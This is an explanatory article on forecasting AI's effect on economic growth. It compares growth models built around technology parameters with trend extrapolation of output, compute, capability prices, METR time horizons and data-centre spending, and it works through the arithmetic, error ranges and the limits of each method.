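# Forecasting AI's effect on economic growth: growth models with a technology parameter versus trend extrapolation

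## What is being forecast, and the two ways to forecast it

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth estimate how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use artificial intelligence. Economists, banks and AI researchers have published many since 2023, and the estimates vary unusually widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, puts the range for the coming decade at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

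Forecasters mostly arrive at such figures in one of two ways. Some use a growth model, a set of equations that links an economy's output to its inputs. The model includes one or more technology parameters, which are numbers that represent how much AI can do, how widely people use it or how much it saves. Others use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it without modelling what produces the data.

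### The quantities

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces for final use in a year. Growth forecasts nearly always concern real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. GDP also rises when more people work, even if nobody gets richer, so many forecasters prefer GDP per person or labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US growth since 1947 at about 3 percent a year for GDP and about 2 percent for productivity.

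Output per hour also rises when firms buy more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for this by measuring output per combined unit of labour and capital, so its growth is the part of output growth that more inputs do not explain. If a bakery doubles its bakers and ovens and bakes twice as much bread, its TFP stays the same, but if it bakes 10 percent more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP rises 10 percent.

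AI usually raises TFP by less than it raises GDP, because higher productivity makes it worth building more machines and data centres, which add output of their own. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In the middle scenario of its three, AI has raised TFP by 3.1 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent at the start of 2030.

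Both percentages are relative to the path the economy would have taken without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that on this no-AI path GDP grows by 2.0 percent a year and TFP by 1.0 percent. If output in 2024 is 100, it reaches 112.7 by the start of 2030 on the no-AI path and 122.1 in the middle scenario, which is 8.3 percent higher.

Nobody will ever observe the no-AI path, and a steady 2 percent is a stronger assumption than it looks. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth per person has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's article, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to maintain 2 percent growth. If so, growth without AI might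 fall below 2 percent, and AI could have a large effect relative to the no-AI path while the growth rate in the official statistics barely changed.

Growth rates are percentages, so it is easy to confuse a percent change in growth with a change in percentage points. In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 2.4 percent in 2030 instead of 2.0, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or 20 percent. A reader who sees "AI adds 20 percent to growth" without the baseline could take it to mean 20 percentage points, which is fifty times the actual increase.

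The distinction between a level effect and a growth effect matters more than any of this for forecasts that look past the next decade. A level effect is a one-time rise in how much the economy produces, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in how fast output grows. Baily, Byrne and colleagues use the light bulb as an example of a level effect in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). Output per hour grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Once the market was full, it stayed higher but its growth fell back.

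Suppose AI lifts growth from 2 to 3 percent for ten years. If the boost then ends, the economy stays about 10 percent larger than it would have been. If the extra point lasts, the gap widens to 63 percent by year fifty. Growth data from the first decade would be the same in both cases. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, expect both a temporary boost from automating the production of goods and services, which stops once the whole economy has adopted AI, and a permanent one from AI that helps people find new ideas. They say the size of the permanent boost is difficult to quantify.

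### Growth arithmetic

If output multiplies by M over n years, the yearly growth rate is

g = M^(1/n) − 1

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year, and after another 15 years at that pace it is a hundred times its original size. At 2 percent a year an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 7 percent it doubles in ten.

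Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise forecasters to start with levels, by first estimating how much richer the country will be in 15 years and only then converting that into a yearly growth rate. They were responding to predictions from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas expect that most people would name much lower rates if they started from the level. Their own "reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent a year. This is far below the industry predictions but would still roughly double the economy in 15 years, whereas ordinary growth of 2 percent would add 35 percent.

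Growth will not jump immediately, so the rate required in later years is higher. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of those 15 years, doubling on schedule requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

The exercise is worth doing because it tests whether a forecaster believes the forecast, but it cannot show what the economy will do. Someone with reasons to expect a tenfold rise can go through it and still answer 16.6 percent, and Moll and Imas acknowledge that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits.

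### What forecasters have published

At the low end, Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the effect on the whole economy from savings on individual tasks. The working-paper version puts the gain in TFP at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. At the high end is GATE, a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists it along with more than a dozen others, including an early and much-quoted one from Goldman Sachs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public rather than using either method themselves.

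| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Figure | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024, journal version 2025 | TFP, total gain | at most 0.66% | 10 years | growth model |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | productivity growth, yearly addition | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 10 years | extrapolation from past technologies |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | March 2023 | US labour productivity growth, yearly addition | about 1.5 points | 10 years after wide adoption | estimate of the work AI can do |
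| Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | US GDP growth per year, from all causes | 2.5% (median) | 2030 and 2050 | survey |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | US GDP, level above the no-AI path | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% | start of 2030 | growth model, three scenarios |
| GATE, in Cunningham | March 2025 | world output growth per year, from all causes | 30% | by 2035 | growth model |

The figures can't be compared directly because some are totals over several years and others are yearly rates, some measure TFP and others GDP, and some include only the growth AI adds while others include all growth. Even careful writers sometimes mix these measures. AI Frontiers reports a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's figure and a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18 percent a year. It divides 18 percent by 0.71 percent, which is a ten-year total from an earlier draft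 of Acemoglu's paper. If both figures are yearly rates, the ratio is above 200, and it still compares GDP with TFP. Cunningham lists GATE's 30 percent as "annual excess growth", but it is total growth. World output already grows by about 3 percent a year, so the excess is closer to 27 percentage points.

Two forecasts can also use the same number for very different quantities. Goldman Sachs wrote that AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, a level effect worth about 0.7 points of growth a year. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports that ARK Invest, an investment manager, has called real GDP growth of 7 percent a year plausible. That rate would double the economy in a decade.

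Acemoglu's paper yields different yearly figures for TFP and GDP, both of them sound. The TFP gain comes to about 0.07 points a year. The GDP gain is larger, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade by MIT's account, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a midpoint of 1.25 percent into 0.12 points a year.

Differing time horizons cause similar problems. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a TFP gain of 0.7 percent, into 0.12 points a year, because the gain builds up over six years rather than ten. Annual averages also hide the timing of growth. In the most extreme of the three scenarios, GDP ends up 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, an average gain of 4.7 points a year over six years. But most of the gain comes late, and growth in the last twelve months is 15.4 percent,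 more than 13 points above the no-AI rate.

People tend to define a forecast more carefully when they bet money on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a wager that Moll and one partner made with three people who expect faster growth. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump does not count. The fast-growth side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20 percent.

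### The two methods

Aghion and Bunel use both methods in one short note. They base their extrapolation on how earlier technologies affected labour productivity growth. In Europe, it rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, as factories electrified. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent after 1995, with computers and the internet. If AI resembles electricity, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, and if it resembles computers, 0.8. This calculation uses no information about what AI can do. An extrapolator has to explain why the old pattern should hold again and why this series is the one to extend. In 1970, extending the trend in computing power would have given a very different forecast from extending the trend in income, though both were steady. As Jones notes, a desktop computer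 has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, a rise of some 40 percent a year. US income per person kept growing at 2 percent a year.

For their other estimate, Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes on by the savings on that work. Their preferred inputs give 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year. A forecaster using this method has to estimate each parameter for the years in question and justify the equation that links the parameters to output. The parameters alone are hard to estimate, and the inputs that Aghion and Bunel find in the research literature give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

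Aghion and Bunel's two results roughly agree once both are expressed as labour productivity. Cunningham gives a long-run multiplier of about 1.5 for converting their TFP gains into labour productivity gains, which raises 0.68 to about 1.0, inside the range from past technologies. The inputs are so uncertain, though, that this agreement is weak support for either number. The two methods also overlap in practice, because a model's parameters can come from extrapolated trends. To judge how much use of AI would pay for itself, Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would keep falling 22 percent a year for a decade.

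Many models, unlike simple trend lines, are also nonlinear, meaning that doubling the parameter need not double the effect. If machines take over 45 percent of the hours in a ten-hour job, and do that work instantly and at no cost, a worker finishes 1.8 times as many jobs as before. If they take over 90 percent, twice the share, the worker finishes ten times as many as before. The remaining hours limit the worker's output, so each additional hour automated raises output by more than the previous one.

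AI's effect on growth at a given level of automation depends on the model's equations. In GATE, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of all useful tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent in total. So a parameter of about one half can imply a one-time gain of 19 percent in one model and growth near 30 percent every year in another.

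Korinek and colleagues hope that a shared model will let people state their disagreements about AI and the economy as disagreements about a few measurable parameters. Some forecasters go further and leave only one parameter open, so that the forecast depends on its value. This may show two people exactly where they disagree, but it may also make a dispute about the equation, or about how firms behave, look like a small difference over one number.

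## Fitting a trend to past output

To forecast growth from past output, a forecaster chooses a data series (such as US income per person or world output), a start date and a type of curve. Software finds the version of the curve that passes closest to the data. The forecaster then extends it beyond the last observation and adds a range for error. The three initial choices are matters of judgement, and they can change the forecast from 2 percent growth forever to infinite output within a few decades.

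### Constant growth

The most common choice is US GDP per person since about 1870, with an exponential curve, on which output Y grows by the same percentage every year:

Y(t) = Y(0) × e^(gt)

Taking logarithms turns this into ln Y(t) = ln Y(0) + gt, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate g. The forecaster plots the logarithm of income against time, fits a straight line and reads off the slope.

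The trend line fits US income per person very well, with a slope of about 2 percent a year. At that rate income rises nearly 20-fold in 150 years, and another 75 years would multiply it by 4.4. An earlier start gives a slightly lower slope. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts in 1820 and gets 1.7 percent, which would multiply income by 3.5 over 75 years.

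The type of curve is open to dispute even for recent data. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that TFP in many countries and periods has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by 1 each year, it reaches 170 after 70 years, and its annual growth rate falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. If it instead grows by 1 percent each year, it reaches 201.

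The exponential fit implies that growth will stay near 2 percent as AI spreads, as it did when electricity and computers spread. A forecaster who relies on it assumes that AI's effect will be about as large as theirs and will arrive about as fast. Jones puts great weight on the steadiness of the trend, but still thinks growth could well accelerate if machines learn to perform every task that people do.

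The fit also doesn't show how much AI contributes to growth, because the 2 percent could be either a forecast without AI or one that already includes its effect.

Extrapolating 2 percent growth assumes that whatever has sustained it will last. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that it will. Over the past 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially while income growth held steady, so each percent of growth seems to have taken more researchers than the last. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, and growth in the number of researchers will probably slow with it. Davidson therefore thinks that, without advanced AI, economic growth is more likely to fall below the old trend than to stay on it.

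### How wide the error range should be

Suppose annual growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each year's growth is independent of the others. Over 50 years, the good and bad years largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the 50-year average is 3/√50, or about 0.4 points, so the average has a two-in-three chance of landing between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. That range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the underlying rate were exactly 2 percent and never changed.

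Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, let the underlying growth rate drift. They filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years from data on GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their model treats each country's income as a shared global trend plus a national deviation that fades very slowly. It gives a two-in-three chance that US growth will average between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year over the next 50 years, and between 0.7 and 2.6 percent over the next 100. Growth at the low end of the 100-year range would double US income per person, while growth at the high end would raise it about 13-fold. The equivalent 100-year range for the world is 1.1 to 3.0 percent. Their 90 percent ranges for single countries are typically 5 percentage points wide at 50 years.

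The model has a parameter for how far the growth rate can drift, and a century of data hardly constrains it. Müller and colleagues had to begin with a prior, a spread of values they considered plausible, and the data barely changed it. When they chose a prior that allowed more drift, the forecast range widened and the median forecast fell. So the width of the range depends heavily on what the forecasters believed beforehand, even though it looks like the most objective part of the exercise.

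*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) gives similar numbers. Its median forecast for growth in world GDP per person between 2010 and 2100 is 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it may look, because a 90-year average can hide a short burst of it. Eighty years at 2 percent followed by ten years at 30 percent average out at 4.8 percent, about two and a half standard deviations above the median. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average at least that high has a chance of roughly 1 in 140. Davidson also discusses a survey of growth experts that produced the same mean and standard deviation. Its organisers showed the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 only and did not ask about explosive growth, so the answers may understate how likely the experts would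 have said it was if asked.

Ranges like these have a mixed record. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used about 150 years of data, mostly from rich countries, to reconstruct the forecasts that six statistical models would have given at the time. They used 68 percent ranges, which should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. For series such as growth in GDP per person, one of the better models had hit rates mostly around 61 to 80 percent for forecasts 10 years ahead and 53 to 78 percent for 25 years. At 50 years, none of the six was reliable. These results are decent support for using a statistical range as the no-AI path up to about 2050. They are little help in forecasting AI's effect, because no country in the data went through anything like the automation that predictions of explosive growth assume.

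### Growth that speeds up as output rises

Over thousands of years growth has been anything but constant. By Davidson's account, world growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. An exponential curve can't fit that history. A simple curve that can fit it makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

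Here dY/dt is the yearly increase in output, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = s × Y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate stays at s and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy expands, and each doubling of output multiplies it by 2^B. With B at 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41 percent.

On such a curve output becomes infinite at a definite date. Moving every Y to one side of the equation and integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives

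Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side shrinks as time passes, so Y must grow to match it. When the right-hand side reaches zero, Y is infinite. That happens at

t = Y₀^(−B) / (sB) = 1 / (B × g₀)

where g₀ = s × Y₀^B is today's growth rate. With growth at 3 percent a year, B = 0.5 gives 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years, and B = 0.1 gives 333 years.

With B at 0.5, infinitely many doublings take a total of 67 years, because each takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The next three take 19.5, 13.8 and 9.8 years.

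One objection to the fitted equation is that it predicts infinite output, which nobody expects. Davidson replies that most scientific models hold only within limits, and that physical resources would stop the acceleration at some point. The equation also gives the date at which growth passes 30 percent, which is more useful to a forecaster.

| B | Years until growth reaches 30% | Size of the economy by then, relative to today | Years until output is infinite |
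|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 10 billion times | 333 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 10,000 times | 133 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100 times | 67 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 times | 33 |

All rows start from growth of 3 percent a year. Extending this trend therefore requires estimating one uncertain parameter, as many growth models do, and the forecast is very sensitive to it.

### Estimates from the long record

In 1960, Roodman recounts, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to roughly 1 percent a year. Births per woman halved between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, and the population data up to 1960 showed no sign of this. When Roodman fitted his own version to population data that included the decline, the median date for infinite population moved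 to 2175.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and estimated B at 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another. He had no output series of that length and assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, in which case output and population grow together.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted a different curve to two million years of world output. In it, the economy grows at a constant rate within each of three periods, which Hanson calls hunting, farming and industry, rather than speeding up smoothly. Growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. World output most recently took about 19 years to double, so another hundredfold increase in the growth rate would mean doubling roughly every 70 days. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a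 century. This caution is appropriate because three periods provide only two transitions from which to estimate the size and timing of a third.

Roodman's study is statistically the most careful of these. His preferred series has 36 observations of world output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He calculated output by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. The income estimates go back only to the year 1, so he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and filled the gap by assuming that income rose along with population. Most of the early growth in estimated output is therefore population growth.

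Roodman also modelled the errors explicitly. In a reply to Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, he explained that if a forecaster writes a curve and adds an unspecified error term, any curve fits the data, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs any mismatch. In his model, random shocks arrive continuously, and each one, such as a plague or a lucky invention, affects all later growth. He could therefore calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it.

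His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 8 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Estimates of B range from 0.43 to 0.63 in other versions of the series, which include older data or use yearly figures after 1950. If growth starts at 3 percent, output becomes infinite in 78 years with a B of 0.43 and in 53 years with a B of 0.63.

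The model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite. A forecaster should ignore this number because it assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, which is doubtful.

Roodman's date of 2047 also conflicts with the formula above. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, output reaches infinity 61 years after 2019, in 2080. For the curve to reach infinity in 28 years, growth in 2019 would have to be about 6.5 percent. The fitted curve does run that high. Davidson reports that the model's median for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, more than twice the actual trend.

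The gap between the fitted trend and actual output has been growing for decades. In Roodman's fit, each observation of world output from 1990 onwards falls between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what the model would have predicted from the preceding observation. No single result is remarkable, but if shocks are independent, as the model assumes, the chance of four observations in a row below the 30th percentile is under 1 percent. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against the model, because the run stands out only in hindsight. Roodman also finds that growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts.

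Davidson built a variant that ties the forecast to recent growth of about 3 percent. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, almost 40 years later than with Roodman's model, and its 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870. When he also gave ancient data less weight, the median moved to about 2090. These later dates are more credible extrapolations from the long-run record, because a forecast for the next few decades should at least start from the current growth rate.

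### Objections to the accelerating trend

Much of the early series is close to guesswork. Roodman used error margins of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE and 75 percent for the year 1. When he moved all the figures to the low end of their margins and then to the high end, the median date shifted only to 2050 or 2043. Davidson explains that the date moves so little because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is today, which is enough to make any curve of this type accelerate towards infinity.

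This reply supports the date better than it supports the curve. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, growth sped up only once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900, as Garfinkel proposes. Growth could speed up again, but a single past increase gives no basis for predicting when. The start date of the data matters here too. When Davidson fitted Roodman's model to data beginning in 1300 or earlier, it gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability above one half. When he dropped everything before 1600, the probability no longer exceeded one half.

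The recent slowdown is harder to reconcile with the equation. Davidson points out that growth has stalled before and then recovered, though he concedes that the comparison is weak. Growth was slow from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and world output did not rise at all between 1200 and 1400. But in the equation, growth depends on the size of the economy, not on time, and output rose only 1.7-fold during the first of those periods, compared with 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. With B at 0.55, the later increase should have made growth two and a half times as fast, but growth did not speed up.

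Growth in the richest countries has been roughly constant for even longer, about 120 years by Davidson's estimate, while their GDP rose 10- to 15-fold. Some of the growth in world output since then came from poorer countries catching up, which cannot continue indefinitely. When Roodman fitted his model to French GDP per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the model's median prediction.

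Davidson attributes the slowdown to population, and this explanation changes how useful the long trend is as a forecast. For most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people rather than richer people, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the same work. More people had more ideas, and an idea can spread to everyone without running out, so output, population and technology each helped the others grow. As evidence that population drove technology, Davidson cites Kremer's finding that in five regions isolated from one another, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a very small sample, and other differences between them could have produced the same ranking.

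From about 1880, families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then raised living standards instead of enlarging the population, which ended the feedback loop between output and population. If this is right, the theory predicts the slowdown, which is therefore a reason not to extend the accelerating curve past 1880 but no reason to reject it as a description of earlier centuries. Davidson agrees that nobody should trust the curve by default today.

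Davidson thinks the acceleration could resume if AI systems became good enough to replace human workers, including researchers, since an economy can build more AI systems as its output grows. The forecast then depends on whether and when such systems arrive, and data on past output contain no information about that. In his 2021 report, he estimated the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report he puts the overall probability at about 30 percent. To judge when the AI might arrive, he used surveys of AI researchers, the histories of comparable technologies and estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain.

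## Fitting a trend to compute and converting it into output

Many forecasters extrapolate data on AI itself, such as compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run AI systems), rather than data on past output. They fit the trend as they would for income, but the result is a number of calculations, a price, a task length or a sum of money, which they must then convert into GDP.

### The series

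Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading language models it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts last updated in November 2026. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending. Epoch AI finds that spending also accounts for most of the growth in training compute for AI models of all kinds, which has been 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

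A second series follows the price of a fixed capability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standardised tests, in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

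This trend depends heavily on the capability chosen. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a capability is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so extending the early rate gives a price forecast that is far too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

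METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Human time here is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

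The other two series are in dollars. AI companies' revenue was tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026). Spending on data centres is much larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Not all of this goes into AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

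### How long the trends can last

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The usual version is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. Early on, the logistic curve falls short of the exponential curve K × e^(r(t − m)) by the fraction y/K. When y is 1 percent of the ceiling, the curves differ by 1 percent, much less than the error in any of these series.

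The table starts from METR's 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves whose ceilings are invented.

| Date | No ceiling | Ceiling of 270,000 hours | Ceiling of 2,700 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Today | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| In one year | 272 | 272 | 250 |
| In two years | 2,740 | 2,720 | 1,370 |
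| In three years | 27,600 | 25,100 | 2,460 |

All three curves fit the past equally well, but after three years the highest forecast is eleven times the lowest. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is high.

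To estimate when growth must slow, a forecaster has to look at the resources it uses. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold, so the share of the total that these runs need doubles every year. If the largest run used 3 percent of the world's AI compute today, the largest run in five years would need nearly all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far expanded their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI says this may end within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the whole industry can add compute.

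Longer training runs are another source of compute growth that is running out. Epoch AI estimates that leading training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold.

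Electricity and construction set limits that are easier to check, because companies plan large sites years ahead. The largest data centres already need close to a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million US homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that the largest has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year, so a developer who wants to sustain 5-fold growth will have to spread training over several sites or find compute elsewhere.

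The best argument for extrapolation is that developers have often found another source of growth when one ran short. They have a lot of money at stake, and their substitutions can keep the overall trend steady even though none of its parts is. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year for well over a decade, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, despite the limits it describes. Even the companies have underestimated their own spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four big spenders' plans for 2026 totaled a little over $640 billion in January and had risen by about $90 billion by October.

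Forecasts of capability have also tended to be too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 because recent progress seemed faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November are close to Cotra's original median, although METR used different tasks. Extrapolating the trend with a small upward adjustment worked well here, though over less than a year.

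This record is good support for extending a trend by a year or two, but weaker support for extending one to 2035. Some of the trends have already changed. The computing power of chips sold grew about 6-fold in 2023, more than twice as fast as now. Time horizons, by contrast, are now growing faster than before. METR (2026) reports that they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, roughly half the current pace.

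### Counting spending as output

The simplest conversion is to divide AI spending by GDP. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is up to 1.8 times the 2025 total. If spending keeps growing by a factor of 1.8 every year, it reaches $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028, $4.4 trillion in 2029 and $7.9 trillion in 2030, which is about a quarter of today's US GDP.

That forecast is hard to believe. All US private investment, including housing, factories and software, is less than a fifth of GDP. Fitzgerald expects spending to accelerate in dollar terms and thinks it will likely total $1 trillion in 2027. That would be growth of about 37 percent, and at that pace spending would reach $2.6 trillion in 2030, a third of the first forecast.

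Finance is the limit to watch for this series. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies can borrow, and they may earn much more from AI later, but they can no longer pay for large spending increases out of spare cash.

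Even if the spending forecast were right, the conversion assumes that each dollar of spending adds a dollar to US output. Imports break this assumption. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and then subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a US company buys a $30,000 AI chip from Taiwan. Investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000 and GDP stays the same. GDP does include the wages of the Americans who install the chip and put up the building that houses it, as well as any profit a US designer earns on the chip.

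Most of the spending is on equipment. The investment manager PIMCO calculates that US imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, compared with about $16 billion for data-centre buildings. It estimates that AI investment could have added a percentage point to US growth in 2025 if companies had bought the equipment domestically, but that AI-related activity actually contributed about half a point. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Federal Reserve economists. In the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, AI spending contributed about 0.73 points. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, and without imported AI equipment the contribution would have been larger. These figures are approximate because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

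Higher prices also inflate the spending series. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Real GDP leaves out price rises, so a company that pays twice as much for the same chips has doubled its spending without adding to output. And when an electrician moves from building homes to building data centres, GDP includes more data-centre investment but less housing investment.

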